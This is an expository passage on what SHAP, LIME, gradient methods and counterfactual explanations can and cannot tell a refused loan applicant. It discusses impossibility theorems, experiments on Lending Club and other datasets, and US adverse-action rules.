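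Better estimates don't make the results easier to read. Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand is slow and that SPEX can fail where there is no sparse structure. Sometimes the extra detail isn't needed, because one score per component is enough to find a few that matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, small components of the model, that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. The paper scored each head separately and dismissed interactions as unnecessary for this purpose. Switching off the five heads it found with 300 evaluations harmed the model's mathematics about as much as switching off the five that ProxySPEX found with 500. ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads, against 1,024 for the simpler method, but it had a tenth of the evaluations that its developers used in similar experiments.

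## Predicting what happens when a feature changes

A negative SHAP score for the loan amount doesn't imply that a loan applicant would lower her estimated risk further by asking for more. This is true even for a model with a single feature, where there are no interactions.

Suppose the model is f(x) = 0.8x² − x, where x is the loan amount measured from the average loan, in suitable units, and f is the estimated risk on some scale. The applicant has x = 1, so her output is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The baseline is the file of past applicants, whose values of x have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, so their average output is 0.8 · 0.6 − 0 = 0.48. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference between her output and that average, which is −0.2 − 0.48 = −0.68. The score is negative, but the slope of f at x = 1 is 1.6 − 1 = +0.6. If she asks for slightly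 more, say x = 1.1, the output rises from −0.2 to about −0.13.

The score correctly measures how far her output is from the average, which is 0.68 below it, but not how her output would change if x changed. The function falls until x = 0.625 and rises after that. She is past the turning point, so increasing x would raise her output, even though it is still well below the average.

Even with a linear model, a negative score does not mean that increasing the feature would lower the prediction. In the earlier linear example, each extra thousand borrowed added 0.1 percentage points to the risk. An applicant who wants 20 thousand less than average scores −2, although a larger loan would raise her risk. A reader who knows how far she is from the average can divide the score by that distance to recover the slope, −2 / −20 = 0.1. The same division does not recover the slope in the quadratic model,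 where it gives −0.68 / 1 = −0.68.

### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects a large family of attribution methods. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test, the statistical procedure for choosing between two claims. The user picks an input, a feature and a radius δ, and asks how the output changes as the feature moves within δ of its current value while the other features stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. Or the null might be that the output doesn't change. The user then decides whether to reject the null, knowing nothing about this particular model except the scores.

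Let h(φ) be the probability that the user rejects the null after seeing the scores φ. Two numbers measure how good the decision rule h is.

- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, for whichever such model gives the lowest probability.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always rejects the null gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For every kind of blind guessing, the specificity equals 1 minus the sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if an attribution method is complete and linear, then every rule h satisfies

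specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem requires only a narrow form of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP is complete and meets this condition. Integrated Gradients, a method for models with derivatives, does too, under mild conditions on the model. It averages the output's slope with respect to a feature along the straight line from the baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

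The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value within δ of its present value and somewhat beyond, and that the baseline includes some inputs outside that range. One past applicant with a sufficiently different loan amount is enough for the baseline. The theorem also assumes that the models the user considers possible include, for each behaviour in question near the input, models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, because networks with the common ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero) can reproduce any function made of straight-line pieces.

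### How opposite models get the same score

The proof changes the model far from the input, outside the region the user is asking about. For example, let the input be x = 1 with δ = 0.2, and let the baseline be the single input 0, so that the score is f(1) − f(0). Suppose the output rises near the input, with f(x) = x − 1 between 0.8 and 1.2. Below 0.8, let f continue as a line with slope β. Then f(0) = −0.2 − 0.8β, and the score is 0.2 + 0.8β, which can be any number. If the output falls near the input, with f(x) = 1 − x, the score is −0.2 + 0.8β, which can also be any number.

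| Desired score | β if the output rises near the input | β if the output falls near the input |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

Each row contains two models with the same score that respond in opposite ways to a small change. Each column contains three models that behave identically near the input but have different scores.

The general proof works the same way with a distribution of baseline inputs. By linearity, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function, and by completeness it equals the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline distribution. Changing β changes that average without affecting anything within δ of the input. So there is a model where the null is true and another where the alternative is true, both with a score of 0. The user can't tell them apart, so she rejects the null with the same probability,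 h(0), for both. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(0) and the sensitivity at most h(0), which gives the inequality.

The models in this proof are additive, so every interaction score is zero. Adding scores for pairs and larger groups would not help the user here.

A score of zero is no more reliable than a negative one as a guide to what happens when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem doesn't fit this case well, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The fragile lending rule described earlier is a more direct reason for doubt, because there a credit history with a score of zero could decide the outcome. Even scores of zero across a whole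 dataset don't show that a feature has no effect. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model on ring-shaped data whose output depends on a feature even though that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP, as usually computed, fills in absent features independently and so runs the model on combinations that lie off the ring.

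### How often the sign is wrong

A guarantee that holds even for the least favourable model may be too strict a requirement, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed an average case. They took models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a baseline in which x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, they showed that the score and the slope have different signs in at least a quarter of the models but fewer than half.

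The opening example is one of these models, with n = 2 and a = 0.8. For its baseline, the signs of the score and the slope disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws. Using the score's sign to predict the direction of change is therefore right about 70% of the time. But the slope is negative in 69% of draws, so a user who ignored the score and always guessed that the output would fall would do almost as well.

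Training might not produce networks like the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained each network's predictions for the same 20 test inputs. To find out how the predictions actually changed, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies of the input.

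Bilodeau and colleagues set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user has to say whether raising or lowering a feature gives the higher average output, and answers by checking whether the feature's score exceeds a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than it does in 80% of comparison cases, and answers by checking the score's absolute size. They tried 40 thresholds and compared the rates of true and false positives with those of guessing.

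SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Three simpler methods did much better on some tabular tasks: the plain gradient (the slope at the input), SmoothGrad (the average slope over randomly shifted copies of the input) and LIME. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be fairly simple, so that the slope at one point describes their behavior over a wider range.

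The recourse results probably make SHAP look worse than it is. The test used the score's raw sign and ignored whether the feature was above or below its average. A raw sign would fail in the same way on a linear model, where every feature below its average gets a score with the opposite sign to its slope. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set all features to their minimum than when it set them to their mean. No feature is below its minimum, so with that baseline the sign would always be right on a linear model. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which allows the user to interpret the scores in any way.

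Bilodeau and colleagues got LIME's good results with a version that adds random noise to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. LIME's usual procedure for tables groups feature values into bins instead, so we can infer little from these results about the scores a bank would get from it.

### The changes that a score does predict

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives the most useful defence of SHAP on this point, although it covers attribution methods in general. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, approximate the model with a linear function. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features off, while SmoothGrad and the gradient shift them slightly.

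From this, Han and colleagues derived a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best possible linear approximation to the model. If an explanation fits the model well on one set of altered inputs, its error reaches at least d on some other set. For a curved model, d is above zero, so no explanation is accurate for every kind of change. The set where the explanation fails could be far from the original input, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that methods that are both complete and linear can fail right around the input.

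Han and colleagues tested the idea on World Health Organization life-expectancy data and on home-equity credit applications. They altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients best distinguished important features from unimportant ones. When they added a little random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

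Bilodeau and colleagues' tasks involve small shifts, so they favour the gradient. A SHAP score is closer to a measure of how the output would change if the feature were unknown. It measures this exactly in the opening example, where replacing the applicant's loan amount with values from the baseline raises the average output by 0.68. With several features, the score only approximates this change. In the earlier model Y, the credit history scores 10, but losing it lowers the output by 20 points for an applicant with all three features.

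Han and colleagues recommend checking whether a method recovers the model being explained when that model is linear. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a noise-based variant of LIME) return the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They advise using the first three methods for continuous data and methods that switch features on and off for binary data.

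### What knowing more about the model adds

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility result cannot hold in general. If a user knows that the model is linear, she can use the scores to predict what happens when a feature changes. Their result applies to a user who knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, and it leaves open how much more she would need to know. A limit on the model's steepness would not be enough, because the models constructed in the proof can also have gentle slopes.

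Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define when an explanation is informative. They start with the set of models the user considers possible and remove those that give a different prediction for the input. Then they remove those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the second removal makes the remaining set less complex, where complexity means how well models from the set can fit random labels.

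By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can put almost any other input in its own tiny region, so it can fit random labels at those inputs without changing the applicant's scores. SHAP is also uninformative about additive models built from deep trees. It recovers how much each feature contributes to the model's output for this applicant, but not how much the feature would contribute at a slightly different value.

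SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth of the tree, given enough data points. But the proof uses only the sum of the scores, which reveals the model's average output, and a bank could publish that average as a single figure. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense without showing an applicant whether a larger loan would raise her risk.

For gradients, the condition is closer to what she needs. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes are limited in size and change at a limited rate from one input to the next. A model that looks like a straight line from a distance but has tiny, steep ripples fails this condition, because the slope at any point describes only the ripple. A developer could instead attach a certificate to each explanation stating how fast the explanations can change within a certain distance of the input. Günther and colleagues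 conclude that without a guarantee of simplicity or stability, people affected by a decision can deduce nothing tangible from such explanations, and they doubt that current methods would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. Their negative results extend to counterfactual explanations and to rules that hold only with some probability, so a bank can't avoid the problem by replacing SHAP with either of these.

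*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear (some are close to linear combinations of others), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It addresses disagreement among different trained models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study a single model.

### Running the model again

Anyone who can run the model can find out what a change would do more simply, by making the change and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues used this method to get the correct answers in their experiments, with 20 runs per feature. For their SHAP scores on the tabular data, they used 500 sets of features with 100 background inputs, or about 50,000 runs for each input explained.

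They also proved a guarantee for this approach, which they call brute force. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output reacts to a feature anywhere within a range δ, and that only a reaction of at least ε matters. Suppose also that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. The user tries n random values in the range and concludes that the model reacts if any of them changes the output. She never raises a false alarm, and her sensitivity is

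1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Because the output's steepness is limited to L, an output that reaches ε at some value stays above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. This gives the user a target of width 2ε/L in a range of width δ. With L = 1, a range of δ = 0.05 and a reaction of ε = 0.01, the target fills 40% of the range, and five tries have a 92% chance of finding it.

If p features can change together, the target's share of the space falls to (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, with the same numbers as above. The target's share is then 0.4¹⁰, or about one ten-thousandth, and they estimate that the user needs roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity of about 90%. With 20 pixels, the formula gives more than 200 million runs. They also show that no other strategy does much better in the worst case unless the user knows more about the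 model's structure.

The formula assumes that the whole target lies inside the range. If the model's output changes only when all ten pixels are near the end of their ranges, the target is about a thousand times smaller, and the search could take more than 20 million runs. For one feature, the same problem raises the number of runs only from five to eleven. Most applicants' questions involve one or two features, such as the size of the loan, so a bank can answer them with few runs, but applicants usually can't do this themselves because they have only the explanation and not the model.

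### Why advice sometimes has to jump

A refused applicant with no particular change in mind may want the explanation itself to suggest one. She could read each score as advice, with its sign showing which way to move that feature and its size showing how far to move it relative to the others. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call a method recourse sensitive if following this advice leads to a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. They also wanted the method to be continuous, so that people with nearly identical details get nearly identical advice. They proved that for some continuous models no attribution method can have both properties.

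One of their examples is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. The check subtracts the person's average brightness from the background's and squares the difference, x. Suppose it accepts a picture if x² is at least 1, and the user can make the background lighter or darker by up to 1.5. If x is between −1 and −0.5, only darkening works, because lightening can't bring x up to 1. If x is between 0.5 and 1, only lightening works. In between, both work. To point the user in the right direction, the score for background brightness must be negative in the first range and positive in the second. If the score changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between them, and there it gives the user no direction even though either change would work.

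SmoothGrad has this problem. Its score for x² is 2x, which points in a useful direction everywhere except at x = 0. Fokkema and colleagues also computed scores for two real pictures that the check rejected. For one picture, the gradient methods and one variant of LIME suggested a change that would work, while SHAP and another variant of LIME did not. None of the methods suggested a change that would work for the other picture, even though a darker background would have been enough.

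The conflict disappears for models whose accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set. Each rejected person then has a single nearest accepted input, and the direction towards it changes smoothly from one person to the next. A linear score with an approval threshold produces a convex set. The contrast check doesn't, because it accepts pictures at both ends and rejects those in the middle. Adding even one squared feature to a linear model can make the set non-convex.

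When a method can't have both properties, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, since smoothly varying advice is little help to someone if it doesn't show them how to change the decision. They also suggest giving people a set of directions instead of one list of scores. The owner of the picture would learn that she can make the background either lighter or darker, and someone with a slightly different picture would get almost the same set.

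## Finding changes that would reverse a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of an application that the bank would have approved. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000. A bank's system refuses him a loan but would have approved the same application with an income of $35,000. Anyone with access to the system can confirm this with a single run, which is not enough to confirm a SHAP score.

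Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, mainly for people affected by automated decisions. They wanted to help a person understand why a system produced its result and what would have to change to get a better one. Their method doesn't require knowledge of causes in the world or try to describe how the system works inside. David Martens and Foster Provost had published a similar idea for document classification in 2014. They explained a document's category by finding a set of words whose removal would change the category.

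### Searching near the applicant

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), write the search of Wachter and colleagues as one minimisation:

c* = argmin over c of [ yloss(f(c), y) + λ · dist(c, x) ]

Here x is the actual application, c a changed one, f the model and y the result the applicant wants. The term yloss shrinks as the model's output for c approaches y, dist measures how far c is from x, and λ balances the two. If λ is too large, the search stays so close to x that the decision doesn't change, and if it is too small, the search may settle on an application that has little in common with x. The search starts from a random point and improves c step by step, so a different starting point can lead to a different answer.

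The answer also depends on the distance measure. Mothilal and colleagues use a small model that outputs 1 if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features between 0 and 1. Let x₁ stand for income, x₂ for savings and 1 for approval. An applicant with an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.5 scores 0.455, so the bank refuses her. She could close the gap of 0.045 by raising her income to 1.0 or her savings to 0.95.

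- If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest approved application raises only her income, by 0.1.
- If distance is the straight line between the two applications, the nearest one raises her income by about 0.095 and her savings by about 0.021.
- If distance is again the sum, but a unit of income counts as much as five units of savings, the nearest one raises only her savings, by 0.45.

With real loan data, the search has to compare dollars of income with months of credit history. A common solution is to divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the training data. That makes the changes comparable, but it doesn't measure how hard each one would be for this applicant.

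Repeating the search from new starting points may just return the same counterfactual. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, therefore looks for n counterfactuals together and rewards differences between them:

argmin over c₁, …, cₙ of [ (1/n) Σ yloss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/n) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₙ) ]

where yloss(cᵢ) is short for yloss(f(cᵢ), y). For two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 at a distance of 1, and it approaches 1 as they move apart. A higher λ₂ gives the applicant a wider choice, but it can also push the counterfactuals further from her present situation.

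### Finding the features that overturn a decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues generalise the definition of Martens and Provost. They fix one replacement value for each feature, such as the average among past applicants, and look for sets of features whose replacement changes the decision. A set E explains the decision c on an application I if

C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every proper subset E′ of E

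where C is the decision system and I′(E) is the application with the features in E replaced. The second condition, irreducibility, keeps out features that the change doesn't need. A decision can have several explanations or none. The three lending rules with identical Shapley values get different explanations: under "or", only the job and the home together; under "and", either of them alone; and under the fragile rule, any one of the three features.

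With 12 features there are 4,095 sets to try, and with thousands of features it is impossible to try them all. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead use a heuristic search, which requires the system to base its decision on a score.

1. Start with the empty set, which leaves the application unchanged.
2. Of all the sets on the list, take the one that most weakens the score behind the present decision, and run the system with that set's features replaced.
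3. If the decision stays the same, add each remaining feature to the set in turn and put the enlarged sets on the list, leaving out any that contain an explanation already found.
4. If the decision changes, check the smaller sets inside this one and keep the smallest that also changes it.
5. Repeat until the list is empty or the search reaches its limit, which is 30 rounds in the published procedure.

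This order favours short explanations, which aren't always the most useful. If a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack, he can't act on the explanation that it wouldn't have warned a woman. The user can therefore assign a cost to changing each feature, and the search then prioritises sets that change the score most per unit of cost. Setting the cost of changing sex to infinity rules out that explanation and leaves those that consist of several modest changes in habits.

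### What the user has to choose

White and d’Avila Garcez describe most methods with one general formula. Given an application x, a method finds the change δ that minimizes a cost function, provided that x + δ gets a different decision, x + δ belongs to a set P of plausible applications, and δ belongs to a set F of allowed changes. P can contain, for example, applications that resemble many cases in the training data, and F can exclude becoming younger. White and d’Avila Garcez cite a review of sixty methods, which differ in their constraints and cost functions.

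In the method of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the explanation depends largely on which values replace the applicant's own. A 20-year-old who wants a loan for tuition has a short credit history compared with the average applicant, but not compared with other students. Replacing her history with the overall average would make her age look like a reason for refusal, while replacing it with a typical value for student borrowers would not. They suggest that the overall average may suit a manager who wants to know why the system refused someone, but that an applicant who wants advice needs a comparison with similar people whom the system approved.

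The user must also decide how many answers to show. A single one is easy to read, but it hides the alternatives.

### Six explanations for one refused loan

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared their method with SHAP on 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a platform on which private investors fund loans. They used 70% of the loans to train a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict default from 12 features. They simulated a lender that refuses any applicant whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. The refusals are hypothetical, since Lending Club had issued all of these loans.

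SHAP, applied to the decision rather than the probability, ranked the loan amount first for all four refused loans the paper shows. For Loan 1, a request for $28,000, the counterfactual search found six explanations, each a set of features that the researchers replaced with their average values.

| Explanation | Features to replace |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loan amount (too large) |
| 2 | Income (too low), lower end of the credit-score range (too low) |
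| 3 | Income (too low), upper end of the credit-score range (too low) |
| 4 | Income (too low), credit history (too short) |
| 5 | Income (too low), monthly instalment (too large) |
| 6 | Income (too low), balance on revolving credit (too small), share of the revolving credit limit in use (too large) |

SHAP identified the right feature here, because the loan amount is the only one that can reverse the decision by itself. But the ranking doesn't show that a smaller loan would be enough, or that a higher income would help only in combination with another change.

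The six explanations give the applicant only four different courses of action. Explanations 2 and 3 are the same advice, because the two ends of the credit-score range describe one score. Lowering the instalment is not a separate option either. At 13% over three years, every $1,000 borrowed costs about $34 a month, so she can't lower the instalment without borrowing less, and borrowing less is already enough to reverse the decision. One of the four remaining options requires her to owe more on her credit cards while using a smaller share of her limit.

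Loan 4 had the same most important features according to SHAP, but it had fifteen counterfactual explanations, and only the loan amount by itself appeared on both lists. The overcount is larger here. Eleven of the fifteen replace one end of the credit-score range and some other feature, although replacing both ends is enough on its own. Another replaces the instalment and three other features. If the two ends of the range move together, and the instalment moves with the loan, three explanations remain: a smaller loan, a higher income or a better credit score. A plausibility constraint would have produced this shorter list automatically.

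Fernández-Loría and colleagues then allowed only the loan amount and income of Loan 4 to change. SHAP gave each feature a score of 0.5, and changing either one would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the permitted probability of default by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, so the two single-feature explanations became one explanation with both features. The SHAP scores stayed at 0.5 each. Again, the scores did not show whether either change was enough or both were needed, this time in a model trained on real loans.

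The choice of replacement values can also change which reasons a lender reports. In a second analysis, the researchers took each replacement value from a regression, fitted to approved applicants, that predicted the feature from the other eleven. The loan amount then disappeared from the explanations, and income became the main reason for refusal. For Loan 4, the only remaining explanation was an income $32,926 below the expected value. The loan amount disappeared because the regressions predicted all four amounts to within $123. They could do this because one of the predictors was the instalment, which almost determines the amount on these loans. The researchers conclude that similar approved applicants had asked for similar amounts, but the predictions would have been this close however unusual the amounts were, so the analysis isn't good evidence that the amounts were normal.

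### Whether top-ranked features can reverse or fix a decision

Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactuals to test the rankings that LIME and SHAP produce. They randomly chose 200 cases from each of three datasets: Adult-Income and LendingClub, which have eight features each, and German-Credit, which has twenty. For each case, they requested between one and eight counterfactuals, using DiCE or Wachter and colleagues' search method.

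They tested whether a feature was necessary for a decision by letting the search change only that feature. Necessity is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the search found. They tested whether the feature was sufficient by keeping it fixed and letting the search change everything else. Sufficiency is the share found with all features free minus the share found with this one fixed. If fixing a feature guaranteed the decision, the search would find no counterfactuals and the feature's sufficiency would be high.

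In German-Credit, the necessity of each of the three top-ranked features was at most 50% and often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost 100% of the requested counterfactuals. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly. LendingClub was different because it includes the company's own grade for each loan, which indicates repayment. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced a counterfactual when only one was requested.

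Sufficiency was near zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit because the search found almost all the requested counterfactuals without changing the first, second or third feature. Even for grade in LendingClub, sufficiency stayed below 20% when DiCE ran the search.

Some of these figures come from the design of the tests. In German-Credit, the tests compare changing one feature with changing seventeen others at once. Asking for many different counterfactuals from one feature also limits how necessary it can appear. A feature with two possible values has only one alternative, so it can supply at most one of eight counterfactuals, or 12.5%. The LendingClub grade has seven levels, so it can supply at most six of eight. The results for a single counterfactual are the fairer measure because they don't have this limit, and they also show low necessity in German-Credit.

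The sufficiency test is even stricter. Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are related to sufficiency in a probabilistic sense, meaning the share of situations in which the decision stays the same if the feature keeps its value. Their test instead uses a program to search for exceptions, so a feature that preserves the decision in 95% of random situations could still score zero if the program finds a few of the remaining 5%.

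Features with higher scores generally had higher necessity. The only exception in the three datasets was LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, usually the person's education. A top-ranked feature was therefore a better candidate for a change than a lower-ranked one, even though changing it often failed to reverse the decision.

Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often the counterfactuals changed them. In German-Credit, the two features DiCE changed most often were the number of credits an applicant already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th. This disagreement doesn't prove LIME wrong, because DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals and may change features that contribute little to reversing the decision.

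The differences were larger for a neural network that used 222 features from a hospital dataset to predict which emergency patients would be admitted. The correlation between LIME's and SHAP's rankings was almost zero. Changing the feature LIME ranked third produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. LIME's ranking suggested that the network relied mostly on patients' complaints, but DiCE showed that changing demographic features could also alter a prediction. An auditor who used only LIME might have overlooked this question about fairness.

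Mothilal and colleagues conclude that counterfactual rankings and ordinary attributions complement each other, and that the disagreement between them is not a criticism of either. They recommend using both when someone wants to change a decision. Their results support this more clearly than they support replacing one with the other, since the two counterfactual methods also disagreed with each other.

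### Who chooses among the answers, and who can act on them

If several counterfactuals are true, the bank has to choose which to show. It could tell the applicant for Loan 4 to borrow less, earn more or improve her credit score, and each would correctly explain the same refusal. The bank could choose the explanation that is least embarrassing or hardest to dispute. It could also give different advice to two applicants with the same problems. Some changes can't be combined, such as making a picture's background lighter and making it darker in the earlier example.

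In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn that this selection gives decision makers a great deal of power. They also point out that such explanations assume, among other things, that a change in a feature corresponds clearly to something a person can do. The applicant for Loan 1 had a credit history 92 months shorter than average. She can lengthen it only by waiting, and her income and debts will change in the meantime.

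Explanations of this kind also assume that the training data alone can put features on a common scale. Nobody can tell from the spread of incomes in a loan file whether a given applicant could earn another $3,000 by working extra hours or would have to change careers. The explanations also treat features as relevant only to the decision at hand. Someone who takes a second job to qualify for a loan may lose a benefit or have less time to care for a child, and no distance measure in the bank's system includes those losses. An applicant who knows her own circumstances can judge these things, but only for the options that the bank shows her.

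Barocas and colleagues list three more assumptions about the model: it is stable over time, it is monotonic, and it makes only binary decisions. In a monotonic model, increasing a favorable feature such as income never hurts the applicant. If the model isn't monotonic, Mr Jones might be approved for his loan with an income of $35,000 but refused with $36,000. If the lender also sets the interest rate, the decision isn't binary, and an applicant who barely crosses the approval threshold may get a loan on poor terms.

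The stability assumption is a particular problem for methods that look for the nearest counterfactual, because the nearest approved application lies at the boundary between approval and refusal. In the small model above, the refused applicant follows the advice and raises her income from 0.9 to 1.0, which gives her exactly the required score of 0.5. But the bank has since retrained the model on newer data, and the weight on income has fallen from 0.45 to 0.44. Her score is now 0.44 + 0.05 = 0.49, and the bank refuses her again. Raising her savings to 0.95 instead would also have failed, with a score of 0.491.

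The bank could protect her by advising changes that clear the threshold by a margin. If it had searched for applications that reach 0.52, it could have advised an income of 1.0 and savings of 0.7, and the retrained model would have given her 0.51. However, she would have to save more than the original model required. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, so that the bank, not the applicant, bears the risk of retraining. A lender can also make its advice insufficient without retraining the model. With a threshold only 2.5 percentage points stricter, Loan 4 required both changes, where either had been enough before.

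### Whether a single instance explains anything

White and d'Avila Garcez raise a more basic objection, that even a stable and practicable counterfactual doesn't explain much. It doesn't show the relative importance of the features, how the output varies with each of them, or how they interact. Mr Jones learns that an income of $35,000 would have been enough, but not whether each extra dollar helped a little or the system ignored his income until it reached $35,000. He also doesn't learn whether $34,000 would do if he enrolled on an MBA.

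White and d'Avila Garcez base their argument on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. According to Woodward, an explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in the causes to changes in the effect, and that remains true when someone intervenes on the causes. Such a generalisation answers many questions about what would have happened if things had been different, whereas a single counterfactual answers only one. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore require an equation that is at least approximately true near the case being explained, and counterfactuals that the equation supports. They compare a bare list of counterfactuals to a physics that records individual results without looking for the equations that govern them.

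They offer their own method, CLEAR, as an example. Like LIME, it fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs near one case. It also finds actual counterfactuals by running the model, includes them in the regression data, and reports how well the regression predicts them. In one case from the Adult dataset, changing a person's status to married changed the model's output to 0.57. The regression predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04.

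The objection matters more for a developer or an auditor than for Mr Jones, who may care most about the shortest way to get a loan. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that an approximately true equation can be too complicated for people without technical training. They suggest that a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals might be enough for a bank customer. This is close to the combination that Mothilal and colleagues recommend, although White and d'Avila Garcez start from a different theory. They also caution that counterfactuals often make poor advice because changing one feature in real life can change others.

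### What a lender owes a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders in the United States to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that a lender can't simply refer to its internal policies or to the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

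The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains the duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Nor does it have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

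A ranking can meet these requirements, and the commentary describes methods that closely resemble SHAP. The lender may select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. If the total score is the sum of the points for each factor, the SHAP scores are exactly these differences, with the same group as the baseline. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. A model with strong interactions may not have separate points for each factor, so a lender using one can't assume that its SHAP ranking qualifies.

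A single counterfactual might fit this rule less well. The shortest explanation for Loan 1 includes only the loan amount, although income appears in each of the other five. A lender that reported only the loan amount could leave out a principal reason.

The duty to give reasons is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and one about the use of sample forms, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Their withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation or the commentary. The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. They concern disparate-impact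 liability, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

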